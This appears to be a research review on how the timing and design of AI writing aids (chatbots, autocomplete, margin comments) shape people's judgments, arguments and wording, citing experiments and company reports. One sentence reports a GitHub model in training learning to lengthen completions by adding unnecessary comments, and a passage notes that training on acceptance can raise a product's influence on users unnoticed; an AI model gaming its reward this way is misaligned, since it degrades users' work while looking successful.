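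These weights probably overstate the anchoring. A single quick estimate is not very accurate, and the AI's and the specialist's estimates were based on the same cells, so a specialist who ignored the AI could still land nearer to its estimate the second time. Estimates that people made alone were less accurate under the countdown (an average error of 15.3 points, compared with 13.6), so this problem may also explain some of the increase in the AI's weight.

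Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment about whether a sample contained enough tumour cells for a genetic test. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be people giving a different answer on a different day. The AI advice also corrected 29 wrong judgments and reduced the average error overall.

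Giving people more time seems to have the opposite effect, at least on those who trust the AI a great deal. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered 30 science questions. For each, they chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

When people's trust in the AI was high, they were poor at judging when to follow it. In a version of the task where doctors made diagnoses, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong answers when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers therefore added a pause to the science questions. Whenever a participant's trust was above 8, the program showed the AI's answer but made the participant wait ten seconds before choosing. At those moments, people switched to wrong AI answers less often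 than a comparison group without the pause, and their final answers were more accurate.

Delays don't always help. When users' trust was below 5, the program showed a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking, then showed the AI's answer. This did not make users better at deciding when to follow it. The pause that did help came while the advice was on screen and was given to people who trusted the AI too much, so it is unclear from this experiment which of the two differences made it work.

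No group had to pause on every question, so it is unclear whether the pause needs to depend on trust. In a related experiment, arguments against the AI's answer helped more when they appeared only at moments of high trust than when they appeared every time. A real product would have trouble timing pauses or arguments this way. Participants reported their trust in the AI after every question, and the formulas Srinivasan and Thomason tried for inferring trust from behaviour alone did poorly.

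### What verdicts can show about writing

Studies of verdicts have two advantages over studies of writing. Researchers often know what people thought before they saw the AI's advice, and in medicine they usually know the correct answer. They can therefore distinguish people who followed good advice from people who followed bad advice. An essay on whether social media is good for society has no correct answer, so it is harder to tell whether the writer relied too much on the assistant.

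The effect sizes probably do not carry over from one task to another. On five-point scales, a critical summary shown first moved product ratings by 1.48 points, roughly three times as far as biased autocomplete moved opinions of standardised testing. Few people have an opinion about a particular dog leash before they read about it, whereas many have taken standardised tests and may already have a view of them. The summary also stated outright that customers disliked the product, while autocomplete offered a sentence or so at a time for people to use as their own.

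The advice to decide first may be more useful to writers, who could note down their own thoughts before asking an AI, as Mor Naaman does. The courtroom and radiology results suggest that this could work if writers note their answer to the same question they then ask the AI. Stating an opinion once is evidently not enough, since participants in the second autocomplete experiment of 2026 had done so weeks before and still moved towards the assistant's side. They may have forgotten their earlier answers. Because every participant had given one, the experiment can't show whether doing so reduced the shift.

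Writing down a verdict before seeing AI suggestions also protects only the verdict. A diner who notes "three stars, good food, slow service" before opening an assistant will probably keep the three stars, but may still write about prices if the assistant suggests a sentence about them. None of these experiments measured this influence, because participants chose ratings, labels and percentages and did not have to decide which subjects to raise.

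"Before" and "after" are harder to separate in writing than in diagnosis. A radiologist either has or has not recorded a reading when the AI's flag appears. Someone writing a restaurant review may have a firm view of the food, a vague one of the service and none of the prices, so the same suggestion can come too late to affect their view of the food but early enough to settle their view of the prices. The separation is even harder when people have a chatbot for only part of a longer task.

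Forced pauses are the least likely of these remedies to transfer to writing suggestions. The closest equivalent would be to show a grey suggestion and disable the Tab key for ten seconds. That might reduce acceptance, but most writers would find it intolerable every time they paused typing. On a science question, extra time gives people a chance to notice that the AI is wrong. But if one-sided arguments change writers' minds mainly because writers read and think about them, ten more seconds with each suggestion could increase its influence.

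## A chatbot at the start or at the end of a writing task

People may change their minds several times during half an hour of writing, and they can consult a chatbot at any point. Two recent experiments randomly varied when people could use a chatbot.

### A council vote in ten or thirty minutes

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to help with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits and gave up future claims. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept. They had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of cleanup costs, a campaign pamphlet against the offer, a union resolution for it, and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

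A GPT-4o chatbot could answer questions about the documents. The researchers did not give it a side to argue. Some people could use the chatbot only in the first third of the task, some throughout, some only in the last third, and some never. About half of each group had 10 minutes and the rest had 30. In a pilot study without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a list drawn up in advance, each reference to a document, and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. A language model graded the essays, and its scores agreed fairly well with one researcher's for a sample of 100 participants.

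| Average essay score | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Gain from the extra time | 0.71 | 1.22 | 3.91 | 3.01 |

People who started with the chatbot did best when they had 10 minutes, and people who started alone did best when they had 30. The interaction between when people used the chatbot and how long they had is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001).

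The evidence for differences between specific groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, the early and throughout groups both scored higher than the late group, but neither scored reliably higher than people who had no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly, so the lower scores of those who started with the chatbot are only a trend.

The results are somewhat clearer when the groups are combined by how they started. The early and throughout groups started with the chatbot, while the late and never groups started alone. When participants had 30 minutes, those who started alone scored 1.16 points higher on average, a difference of about 2.8 times the standard error. This is decent evidence that starting alone helped, though it would be more convincing if the researchers had planned the comparison in advance.

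Poor reasoning explains only part of the late group's low scores with 10 minutes. Its essays averaged 2.58 valid arguments but scored only 1.86, so penalties outweighed bonuses by 0.7 points. In the early group, penalties and bonuses roughly cancelled out. About 0.8 points of the 1.9-point gap between these groups therefore came from things like writing errors, repetition and missing references. The late group got the chatbot with just over three minutes left, when many people presumably needed to finish their sentences, and 38% said they made little or no use of it.

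### How long a task must be before starting alone pays

Having a chatbot from the start saves time, but people who work alone first use their time better. If scores rise steadily between the two time limits of 10 and 30 minutes, people without a chatbot overtake those with early access after about 19 minutes, and people with late access do so after about 22. These figures are rough because two time limits are too few to show whether the rise is steady. But they are close to the 20 minutes that people took in the pilot study without time pressure. At an ordinary pace, then, the timing of access may make little difference to the score, and starting alone may help only people who spend longer than they would by choice.

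The early group's 10-minute essays scored two thirds as much as the 30-minute essays of people without a chatbot. Saving 20 minutes in exchange for a lower score is worthwhile for a routine reply, but less so for a decision with lasting effects on a city. The score is a count of arguments, so it does not measure whether anyone made the right decision.

### Which arguments came from the chatbot

To better gauge whether participants used the chatbot's arguments, Zhi and colleagues compared the arguments in each essay with those in the chatbot's answers to the same person. Among participants given 30 minutes, the chatbot provided an average of 4.2 valid arguments per person in the early group, 6.7 in the throughout group and 3.7 in the late group. The early and throughout groups received the most arguments, but their essays contained the fewest.

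Extra time led to few additional arguments of their own among people in the early and throughout groups. In the early group, people with 30 minutes made 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them than people with 10 minutes did. The increase was 0.07 in the throughout group, 1.80 in the late group and 2.10 for people without a chatbot.

The figure of 0.07 probably exaggerates the problem. When a chatbot lists nearly seven arguments, few are left for the writer to find alone, and any that the writer would have found anyway count as shared. The total number of arguments doesn't have this flaw, and it shows a similar pattern. The extra 20 minutes added 0.8 arguments in the early group and 1.2 in the throughout group, compared with 2.7 in the late group and 2.1 among people without a chatbot.

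The wording of the essays gives less evidence about the effect of timing. No more than 15% of any group pasted text from the chatbot. The researchers matched each sentence of an essay with the most similar sentence in the chatbot's answers. When participants had 30 minutes, shared words made up 36% of the text in the early group and 34% in the late group, counting only essays with some overlap. Unlike Welzel and Vincent's study, this one had no baseline from people who had not seen the AI's text, so the overlap figures may overstate the influence of that text.

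### One-sided essays and poorer memory

Late access left people's own arguments intact and made their essays more balanced. The researchers measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it. Subtracting that difference from the total number of arguments and halving the result gives the number on the side with fewer arguments, assuming every argument counts as for or against.

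| With 30 minutes | Early | Throughout | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 4.56 | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.12 |
| One-sidedness | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |
| Arguments on the weaker side (calculated) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Documents recalled, out of 7 | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |

The throughout and late groups were both significantly less one-sided than people without a chatbot. In the throughout group, this was largely because people made fewer arguments. The late group made as many arguments as people without a chatbot but gave more space to the other side.

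The late group's drafts show how this happened. One participant wrote about the dangers of the chemical, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer. The chatbot's answer mentioned immediate financial relief and an end to litigation, and the participant added both to the essay. Eight of the 48 people in this group first argued only against the offer, then added about two arguments each in its favour. Averaged over the whole group, these additions could account for up to two thirds of its lead over people without a chatbot in arguments for the weaker side.

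Late answers still affected what people wrote, but here they mostly added what the essays were missing. This depended on the chatbot giving both sides. An opinionated assistant that agreed with the writer might have made the essays more one-sided, especially since the most common late use, reported by 31%, was to seek reassurance about arguments already formed.

After writing, participants summarised the documents from memory. Among those given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled significantly less than people who never had it. People who had it early also recalled less, but that difference was of borderline significance. Among those given 10 minutes, every group recalled about two documents. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with when they had access, so they may not have noticed any effect.

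A chatbot does not always harm memory. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI throughout scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Their essays were no more alike than essays written without AI.

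The two tasks gave people different reasons to remember the material. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their performance affected their pay, and the students most often asked AI to explain concepts. The council members needed the documents only to justify a decision. A chatbot's explanation of gene editing can also add to what a student has read, while a summary of a pamphlet may replace reading it. The gains faded for the few students who mainly had AI write for them.

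### How an early answer could narrow an essay

Zhi and colleagues suggest that people who start with a chatbot become anchored to their initial thoughts. At the start, a participant has seven unread documents and no opinion. They ask the chatbot for a summary, which mentions some documents and arguments and leaves out others. The documents it mentions seem more important, so the participant opens them first, partly to check the summary. The participant is unlikely to use an argument that appears only in an unopened document, even if they have plenty of time left.

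A writer who gets the chatbot's answer late has already read the documents, chosen a side and written most of the essay. The answer can confirm the decision or supply an objection, but it has less effect on where the writer looks for arguments.

The records of what people read fit this account. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout consulted an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for those without it. Few described asking it to do the work for them. Most said they used it to summarise or clarify the documents. That seems a careful way to use a chatbot, but it may have been enough to narrow their search.

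The early group provides the best evidence that the order matters, not just the amount of help. With 30 minutes, it had the chatbot for the first 10 and worked alone for the last 20. The late group worked alone for the same length of time before getting the chatbot. The early group still had the lowest average score of the four groups, which suggests that people need more than time to think for themselves.

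This explanation also fits the reversal under time pressure. With 10 minutes, hardly anyone can read all seven documents carefully and write an essay, so a narrow search does little harm and the summary saves time. Even a late answer arrives before many people have a settled position to test. On this account, early access makes extra time less valuable but doesn't make an essay worse in itself, which is consistent with the small gain of 0.71 points.

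One result fits less well. With 10 minutes, the late group should have done about as well as people without a chatbot, since both worked alone for most of the task, but it scored 0.9 points lower. That could be chance, or the chatbot may have distracted people just as they needed to finish. Inline suggestions cause similar interruptions, but within seconds.

Lower effort could also explain much of the pattern. Someone who is paid a fixed fee and has a decent essay after 12 minutes has little reason to reopen the documents, even if they could easily find more arguments. They would read less, remember less and gain little from extra time, just as the early group did. Paying people for each additional argument would help distinguish the two explanations. The gap should close if they had merely stopped trying, but some of it should remain if the first answer had narrowed their search.

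An experiment with short stories supports the idea that early contributions shape later ones. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a fresh GPT-4 Turbo session at each stage. They measured how much stories from the same prompt differed in meaning. First drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan and AI the draft, or the other way round. After two rounds of AI revision, the stories planned by people were more varied than those planned by AI (0.36 against 0.28). All-AI chains scored about 0.2 and all-human chains about 0.5.

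The same experiment is evidence against a strong version of anchoring. People who revised AI drafts saw the AI's text before writing anything, yet they often dropped or transformed parts of its plot. Their final stories were the most varied of any that mixed human and AI work (0.40). But they had been instructed to be creative, and they had not spent 10 minutes developing the draft themselves. A writer who has built on a chatbot's summary may find it harder to abandon.

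### Three ideas before the chatbot opens

In the other experiment on timing, *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people listed ideas to support a health claim, such as the claim that urine does not help a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the rest could use it only after saving at least three ideas of their own.

| Average | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
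|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 3.87 | 5.57 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Perceived ownership (1–7) | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that using AI from the start reduced the number of original ideas. This effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak because their count included ideas that people developed with the AI's help, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

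The difference in similarity was significant, but part of it comes from the study's design. People in the second group wrote at least three of their five or six ideas before seeing any AI text, so those ideas could not have come from the AI unless people changed them afterwards. A better test of lasting independence would include only the ideas they added once the AI was available.

The measure may also depend on how much AI text people requested. As the researchers describe it, an idea that has similarities *s*₁ … *s*ₖ to the *k* ideas from the AI receives the score

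√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²)

If every similarity is 0.3, the score is 0.60 with four AI ideas and 0.85 with eight, even though the person wrote the same thing. If people who had the AI from the start generated about twice as many AI ideas, that alone could explain the gap between 0.65 and 0.90.

The results for autonomy and ownership are clearer. People who began alone felt more strongly that they were writing and the AI was assisting, and they felt more like the authors. The researchers propose that starting alone increases autonomy, which increases ownership, which increases confidence in one's creativity, which leads to more ideas. Multiplying their estimates for these four links (0.983 × 0.632 × 0.366 × 1.603) gives about 0.36 extra ideas, roughly a fifth of the difference of 1.7. Since participants answered these questions after the task, producing more ideas could also have made them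 feel more capable.

In the same model, similarity to the AI's ideas depended on timing, but neither autonomy nor ownership predicted it. An assistant may therefore make writers feel more like authors without changing how much they use its ideas.

### Access from the start is not always use from the start

Some people delay using AI without being told to. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) gave some students unlimited access to a chatbot and others three prompts with short replies. Six of the eight students with unlimited access began writing before they asked it anything. Five of the eight with limited access would have submitted the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access, but this difference is too small to show that the limit mattered. The study did not vary when students could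 use the chatbot.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), 54 people in team workshops likewise used AI less while generating early ideas than while organising them later. People may find it easier to begin without AI when they know the topic or work with colleagues than when they start with seven unfamiliar documents.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask for users' initial thoughts before helping with tasks that need careful reasoning. This could help someone with an afternoon to spare find arguments they would otherwise never look for, but someone with only 10 minutes could use up the time in which the chatbot helps most. The researchers therefore also suggest that the chatbot ask how long the user has, which would work only if users knew and answered honestly.

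## Autocomplete in everyday use in email, code and hospital letters

Unlike a chatbot, autocomplete appears without the user opening it. The company that makes it decides how long the suggestions are and when they appear, often for millions of people. Several companies have published accounts of how they made these decisions. The accounts mostly describe efforts to save users time without distracting them, and contain little about whether suggestions change what people write.

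### Gmail Smart Compose

Google required Smart Compose to produce 90% of its suggestions within 60 milliseconds, because a response within about a tenth of a second feels instant to people. Smart Compose could finish a phrase while the user was still typing it, whereas suggestions from assistants that wait for a two-second pause often appear while the writer is thinking.

This speed requirement limited the quality and length of suggestions. Chen and colleagues found that a transformer predicted emails better than an older type of network of similar size but took twice as long per suggestion, so Google chose the older type. With one of the older models, suggestions of 11 to 15 words took about three times as long to generate as suggestions of up to five words.

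Google set the confidence threshold separately for each language so that suggestions appeared about equally often in all of them. If the model was less accurate in one language, people writing in it would therefore have seen worse suggestions about as often as people writing in other languages saw better ones.

Google also withheld some suggestions because of their content. When a tester typed "I am meeting an investor next week", the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", and for a nurse it suggested "her". Google then removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. A higher confidence threshold might not have helped, because a model can assign high confidence to a stereotyped pronoun, which may even be correct more often than not. Gendered pronouns are easy to filter because there are few of them, but a list of banned words could not remove the bias towards praise that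 Arnold and colleagues found in suggested phrases for restaurant reviews.

Google trained a small extra model on each user's recently sent emails and blended its predictions with those of the main model to match the user's personal style. This raised the acceptance rate for suggestions by about 6%. But sent emails include accepted suggestions, so unless Google excluded these from the training data, the extra model could have learned the main model's phrases as the user's own style.

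Smart Compose was already in use when Chen and colleagues described it in 2019. Email programs can now also draft or rewrite whole messages on request, producing far more text than Smart Compose could in 60 milliseconds.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

A confidence threshold takes no account of how much a suggestion would help. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, weighs the expected benefit of a suggestion against its cost in the programmer's time. In simplified form, a program should show a suggestion if

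chance of acceptance × time saved if accepted > time needed to read it

Suppose a suggestion takes 3 seconds to read, has a 30% chance of acceptance and would save 8 seconds if accepted. The expected saving is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 seconds, less than the reading time, so the program should hide it. It would be worth showing if its chance of acceptance were above 3/8, or 37.5%.

The rule can favour long suggestions even when people are less likely to accept them. A suggestion that finishes a single word might have a 60% chance of acceptance, save 1 second if accepted and take half a second to read, for an expected gain of 0.1 seconds. A ten-line function might have a 30% chance, save 20 seconds and take 4 seconds to read, for an expected gain of 2 seconds. A company that looked only at acceptance would choose the single word. Mozannar and colleagues found that optimising for acceptance favoured short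 suggestions.

They also used logs from 535 Copilot programmers to predict which suggestions people would reject. Copilot could have hidden a quarter of its suggestions, about 95% of which the programmers would have rejected. This kind of filter raises the acceptance rate without improving any suggestion. If people accept 28 of every 100 suggestions, hiding 25 this way loses about one acceptance and raises the rate to about 36%.

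The code editor Cursor builds a similar rule into the training of its model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example in which the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and scores nothing if it shows none. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

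Training therefore pushes the model to show suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. This matches the time-based rule if reading a suggestion takes a quarter of the time that accepting it saves. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

Time saved is hard to define when a suggestion changes what someone writes. A restaurant reviewer who meant to write "good noodles" might accept a 20-word sentence about the noodles, the service and the price. The suggestion saved the reviewer from typing two words, but a program that counts accepted text would record a saving of 20 words. This error is largest when a suggestion changes the text most, so a product that measures savings this way may favour influential suggestions by mistake.

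### One line or several at Meta

*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta extended its internal programming assistant, used by tens of thousands of engineers, from suggesting single lines to suggesting blocks of code. The blocks had a median length of 325 characters. At first they took about two seconds to generate, so engineers often kept typing before one could appear. When a block appeared, it could push existing code down the screen, which users found jarring.

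Meta cut the median wait for a suggested block of code to 0.75 seconds. It also limited blocks to places where they would not displace the code someone was working on, such as the end of a function. While a block was loading, a spinning icon encouraged engineers to wait for it and probably also gave them a reason to stop working out the next lines themselves.

| Keystrokes saved | Single lines only | After adding blocks | After a new model |
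|---|---|---|---|
| By single lines | 9% | 8% | 10% |
| By blocks | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Total | 9% | 13% | 17% |

The share of keystrokes saved rose from 9% to 17%. Dunay and colleagues credit multi-line suggestions for the increase, but half of it came with a new model that also improved single-line suggestions.

Blocks made up 16% of the suggestions shown but 42% of the characters accepted, so the average block shown supplied nearly four times as much accepted text as the average single line. Engineers accepted about 29% of each kind, but Meta showed blocks only in selected places, so the similar rates do not mean that length has no effect on acceptance. The counts also include text that people accepted and then deleted. One engineer said that the first lines of a suggestion were often good but were followed by several unwanted ones.

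One technical change that made suggestions faster increased the number shown by 26% and the number engineers accepted by 17%. Because the number shown grew more, the acceptance rate fell slightly, and the product looked a little worse by that measure.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

In 2025, GitHub and Cursor both reported gains from showing fewer suggestions. GitHub's figures are for a Copilot feature that suggests edits to existing code near the cursor, and they compare each release with the version then in use. Multiplying the changes in the first two columns gives a rough estimate of how much the number of accepted suggestions changed.

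| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor | −21% | +28% | +1% |

In the last three releases, people accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer to read and reject. This should reduce any influence from suggestions that people read but do not accept, and leave the influence of accepted text about the same.

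JetBrains, which makes programming software, had less clear results. It shows only 31% of the completions its model generates, and programmers accept 31% of those, so fewer than one in ten end up in the code. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a filter that hid unpromising completions raised the acceptance rate by 33–48% in three programming languages, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10–14%. None of these falls was statistically significant. However, each comparison had fewer than 300 programmers, so the filter may well have hidden some useful code.

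The way an editor displays suggestions can affect how many people accept, even when the model stays the same. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments that changed only how the editor handled suggestions. Copilot normally reveals a suggestion gradually as it arrives. Turning this off reduced the number of accepted suggestions by 10% but had no detectable effect on how many accepted characters remained after five minutes. Revealing suggestions gradually may therefore lead people to accept more of them without keeping much more text.

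The editor also sometimes repeated a suggestion in a different form after people had ignored it. Stopping this reduced dismissals by 22%, with no detectable loss of accepted suggestions or retained text. Another experiment removed a 200-millisecond delay before the editor showed suggestions it had already stored. This produced no clear benefit, so the delay stayed. Dismissals rose by 14%, but the margin of error was 26 points, so the experiment can't show whether the delay prevents interruptions.

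Making suggestions longer did not reliably increase the amount of AI text that people kept. Gong and colleagues suspected that programmers were accepting promising but incomplete code and then rewriting it, so they trained the model to write more complete suggestions. In an offline test, the average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters. But users kept significantly fewer characters with five of the versions trained this way than with the existing system. Earlier, a GitHub model in training had learned to produce longer completions by adding unnecessary comments.

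### Coding assistants that act unasked

An assistant can also suggest an edit in a part of the file the programmer is not looking at. In *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026), adding distant edits to Copilot increased the code written through the feature by 23%, but people rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. An early version suggested jumps too often because its training data contained too few examples in which the right choice was not to jump. Adding such examples helped, and further training that penalised unnecessary jumps reduced rejections.

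Other assistants comment on a programmer's work or offer help in a chat without being asked. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) describes a five-day field study in which an assistant offered professional developers help when they made an ambiguous request, declined one of its edits, or committed a set of changes (saved them as a finished step).

A comment after a commit interrupts the developer less than one halfway through the work, because they have reached a natural break. It should also shape their approach less, because they have already made their main decisions. Following up on a declined edit gives the AI a second chance to persuade the developer. They may find this annoying, judging by the Copilot experiment on repeated suggestions, though a follow-up could offer something new.

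*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) cites research showing that developers spend significant time rebuilding their mental context after an interruption. If the display rule counted this time as well as reading time, many unrequested suggestions would not be worth showing. If the suggestion that takes 3 seconds to read also breaks the user's concentration for 5 seconds, it would have to save more than 8 seconds, even if the user were certain to accept it.

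*Need Help?* (2024) recommends that an assistant adjust its timing according to which suggestions the user accepts. This would spare people who reject most suggestions from seeing so many. But someone who accepts a few early suggestions would see more, so small differences in how much people rely on an assistant could grow.

### Discharge letters at an eye clinic

Company reports on autocomplete seldom show whether the finished work was good. A trial at an eye clinic in Freiburg, Germany, offers some evidence, because senior doctors there check every discharge letter junior doctors write.

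*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 junior doctors for a year from January 2024. When they wrote the conclusion of a letter, which covers the diagnosis, treatment and follow-up, an AI assistant suggested a sentence or two in grey text. It drew on the patient's record and used a German language model with about 7 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on 80,000 of the hospital's letters. If a doctor typed "Examination revealed", for example, it could add that there was a metal fragment in the cornea. Doctors could accept a suggestion whole or one word at a time.

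After a four-month baseline, the doctors chose whether to use the assistant. Eleven kept using it, 13 tried it and stopped, and three never turned it on. The 16 who stopped or never started were the comparison group.

| Average | AI users before | AI users after | Others before | Others after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 39.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 44.4 |
| Review rounds per letter | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.23 |

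The AI users' speed rose by 7.2 words per minute, compared with 2.6 for the others. On a 60-word conclusion, they would have saved about nine seconds more than the others. The difference in improvement was statistically significant, although the paper gives its *p*-value as 0.045 in the text and 0.004 in a table.

The assistant may not have caused the extra improvement. The AI users started slower, so they had more room to improve. The study's design also favours the assistant, because doctors it slowed down could stop using it and join the comparison group. Nearly half of the 27 doctors tried it and gave up, which is arguably as important as the gain in speed.

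Words per minute can also rise without doctors saving any time. A doctor who adds a suggested sentence with one key press writes more words per minute, even if they would otherwise have left the sentence out. Heilmeyer and colleagues caution that the result is not direct evidence that doctors spent less time on each letter.

The number of review rounds fell slightly in both groups, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between them. Senior doctors therefore did not appear to send letters back more often because of the AI. However, review rounds do not directly measure a letter's accuracy, and a reviewer may miss a plausible mistake.

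The AI users accepted an average of 31% of suggestions, with individuals accepting anywhere from almost none to all of them. This average is not comparable with the similar rates at Meta and JetBrains. Meta counted only suggestions shown for more than 0.75 seconds, while the hospital's count included text that doctors may have typed past before seeing it in full.

The trial did not test whether the assistant changed the advice in the letters. If the assistant often suggested the same follow-up interval, doctors might have started to recommend that interval more often. This could affect patients without changing anything the trial measured.

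### What the logs leave out

Autocomplete logs usually record which suggestions people accepted, but seldom what they would have written otherwise. Suppose two people accept "Let me know if you have any questions" at the end of an email. One was about to type those words, and the other had planned to end the email without them. The log shows the same acceptance for both, even though the suggestion changed only the second email.

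Companies could measure how often suggestions change people's wording by hiding a small, random share of them and checking what people type instead. Suppose people accept 30% of the suggestions they see, but type the same words after only 12% of those the program hides. At least 18 of every 30 acceptances would then have added words the person would not otherwise have typed at that point. Google did something similar when it compared Smart Compose's predictions with emails people had already written. Researchers would also need to compare topics and opinions.

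Counting the characters that people keep filters out suggestions they accept but soon delete, but it can't show whether a kept sentence expresses what the writer meant or replaced it.

This gap in the data matters more when companies use the data to train their models. Cursor's system handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company can release a new model version and collect enough responses for the next round of training within two hours. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub decided that from 24 April 2026 it would train on individual Copilot users' data unless they opted out. Its product chief, Mario Rodriguez, said training on Microsoft employees' data had already raised acceptance rates.

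People may accept more of a model's suggestions because it better predicts what they intend to write, or because it suggests things they did not intend but find easy to agree with. Training that rewards acceptance encourages both. A company could therefore unintentionally increase its product's influence on what people write, and notice only that the acceptance rate is rising.

Tests and code reviews catch some suggestions that were easy for programmers to accept but wrong, while a restaurant review or an email about a disagreement goes through no such check. Users may also not notice gradual changes in the suggestions. When Gong and colleagues surveyed active users after a week with a new version of Copilot's suggestions, 22 of the 25 who replied had noticed no difference in quality.

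## Side panels, comments and suggestions that take effort to accept

Companies have mostly tried to make autocomplete quick to read and easy to accept, but some researchers have built writing tools that leave more of the work to the writer. These tools move the AI's text away from the cursor, replace it with questions, or make it harder to get. Warnings did little to protect people from biased autocomplete, but a different interface might do better.

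### Comments attached to a passage

According to Reza and colleagues, AI writing tools show suggestions in a separate area more often than in the text itself, where the AI's words can be hard to tell apart from the writer's. That area is often a chat window. If a student asks a chatbot to find wrong verb tenses, it may return a list, and matching each item to a sentence takes more effort than pasting in a corrected version of the whole essay.

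In *AnchoredAI*, Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative that works like a colleague's comments in the margin. The writer makes a request about the whole document, and GPT-4o returns a set of comments, each quoting the exact words it concerns. The program attaches each comment to those words and discards any comment whose quotation it cannot find. If a quoted word occurs several times, the program widens the quotation to the sentence or paragraph until only one place matches.

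In the study, 22 university students used Microsoft Word to revise four sample essays from a college admissions test, two with these comments and two with a chat window. With each tool, they had eight minutes to improve the language of one essay and eight minutes to improve the argument and organisation of another.

| Average | Chat | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, language task | 199 | 35 |
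| Share of essay changed, language task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Words per paste, argument task | 186 | 69 |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with feeling in control | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Mental demand | 52 | 81 |

Students pasted far less text at a time when they worked with comments than when they used a chat window. They also felt more strongly that they had written the revision themselves, but they found the work much more demanding. One student said of the chat window, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

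The two tools' responses differed in length as well as placement. The average chat reply had 302 words, enough for a rewritten essay, while the average comment had 29. A user can't paste 199 words from a 29-word comment, so the smaller pastes may have had little to do with where the comments appeared. A chat window that returned the same short comments as a numbered list would have made a better comparison.

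The language task also matters less for framing. Comments kept students from rewriting sentences that had nothing wrong with them, but this mostly affected wording. In the argument task, where an AI could do more to change what an essay said, the share of the essay that students changed did not differ significantly between the tools. Lou and colleagues did not measure whether the arguments moved closer to the AI's. They conclude that the quality of the revisions was comparable, but report no quality scores in their findings. The students were also revising strangers' essays, so their sense of ownership may differ from that of people revising their own writing.

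### Building a suggestion word by word

A writer can still agree to a comment without much thought. Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose tools that cannot produce a passage unless the writer keeps making choices. (Arnold also led the phone keyboard experiments.)

In the first of two designs, the writer asks a chatbot to revise a text but then has to type out the chatbot's reply, using buttons that show its likely next words, as on a phone keyboard. In the second, the program highlights words in the draft where a different choice might help. Hovering over a highlighted "and" might reveal "is", which hints at another way to continue the sentence. The writer has to work out the rest and type it.

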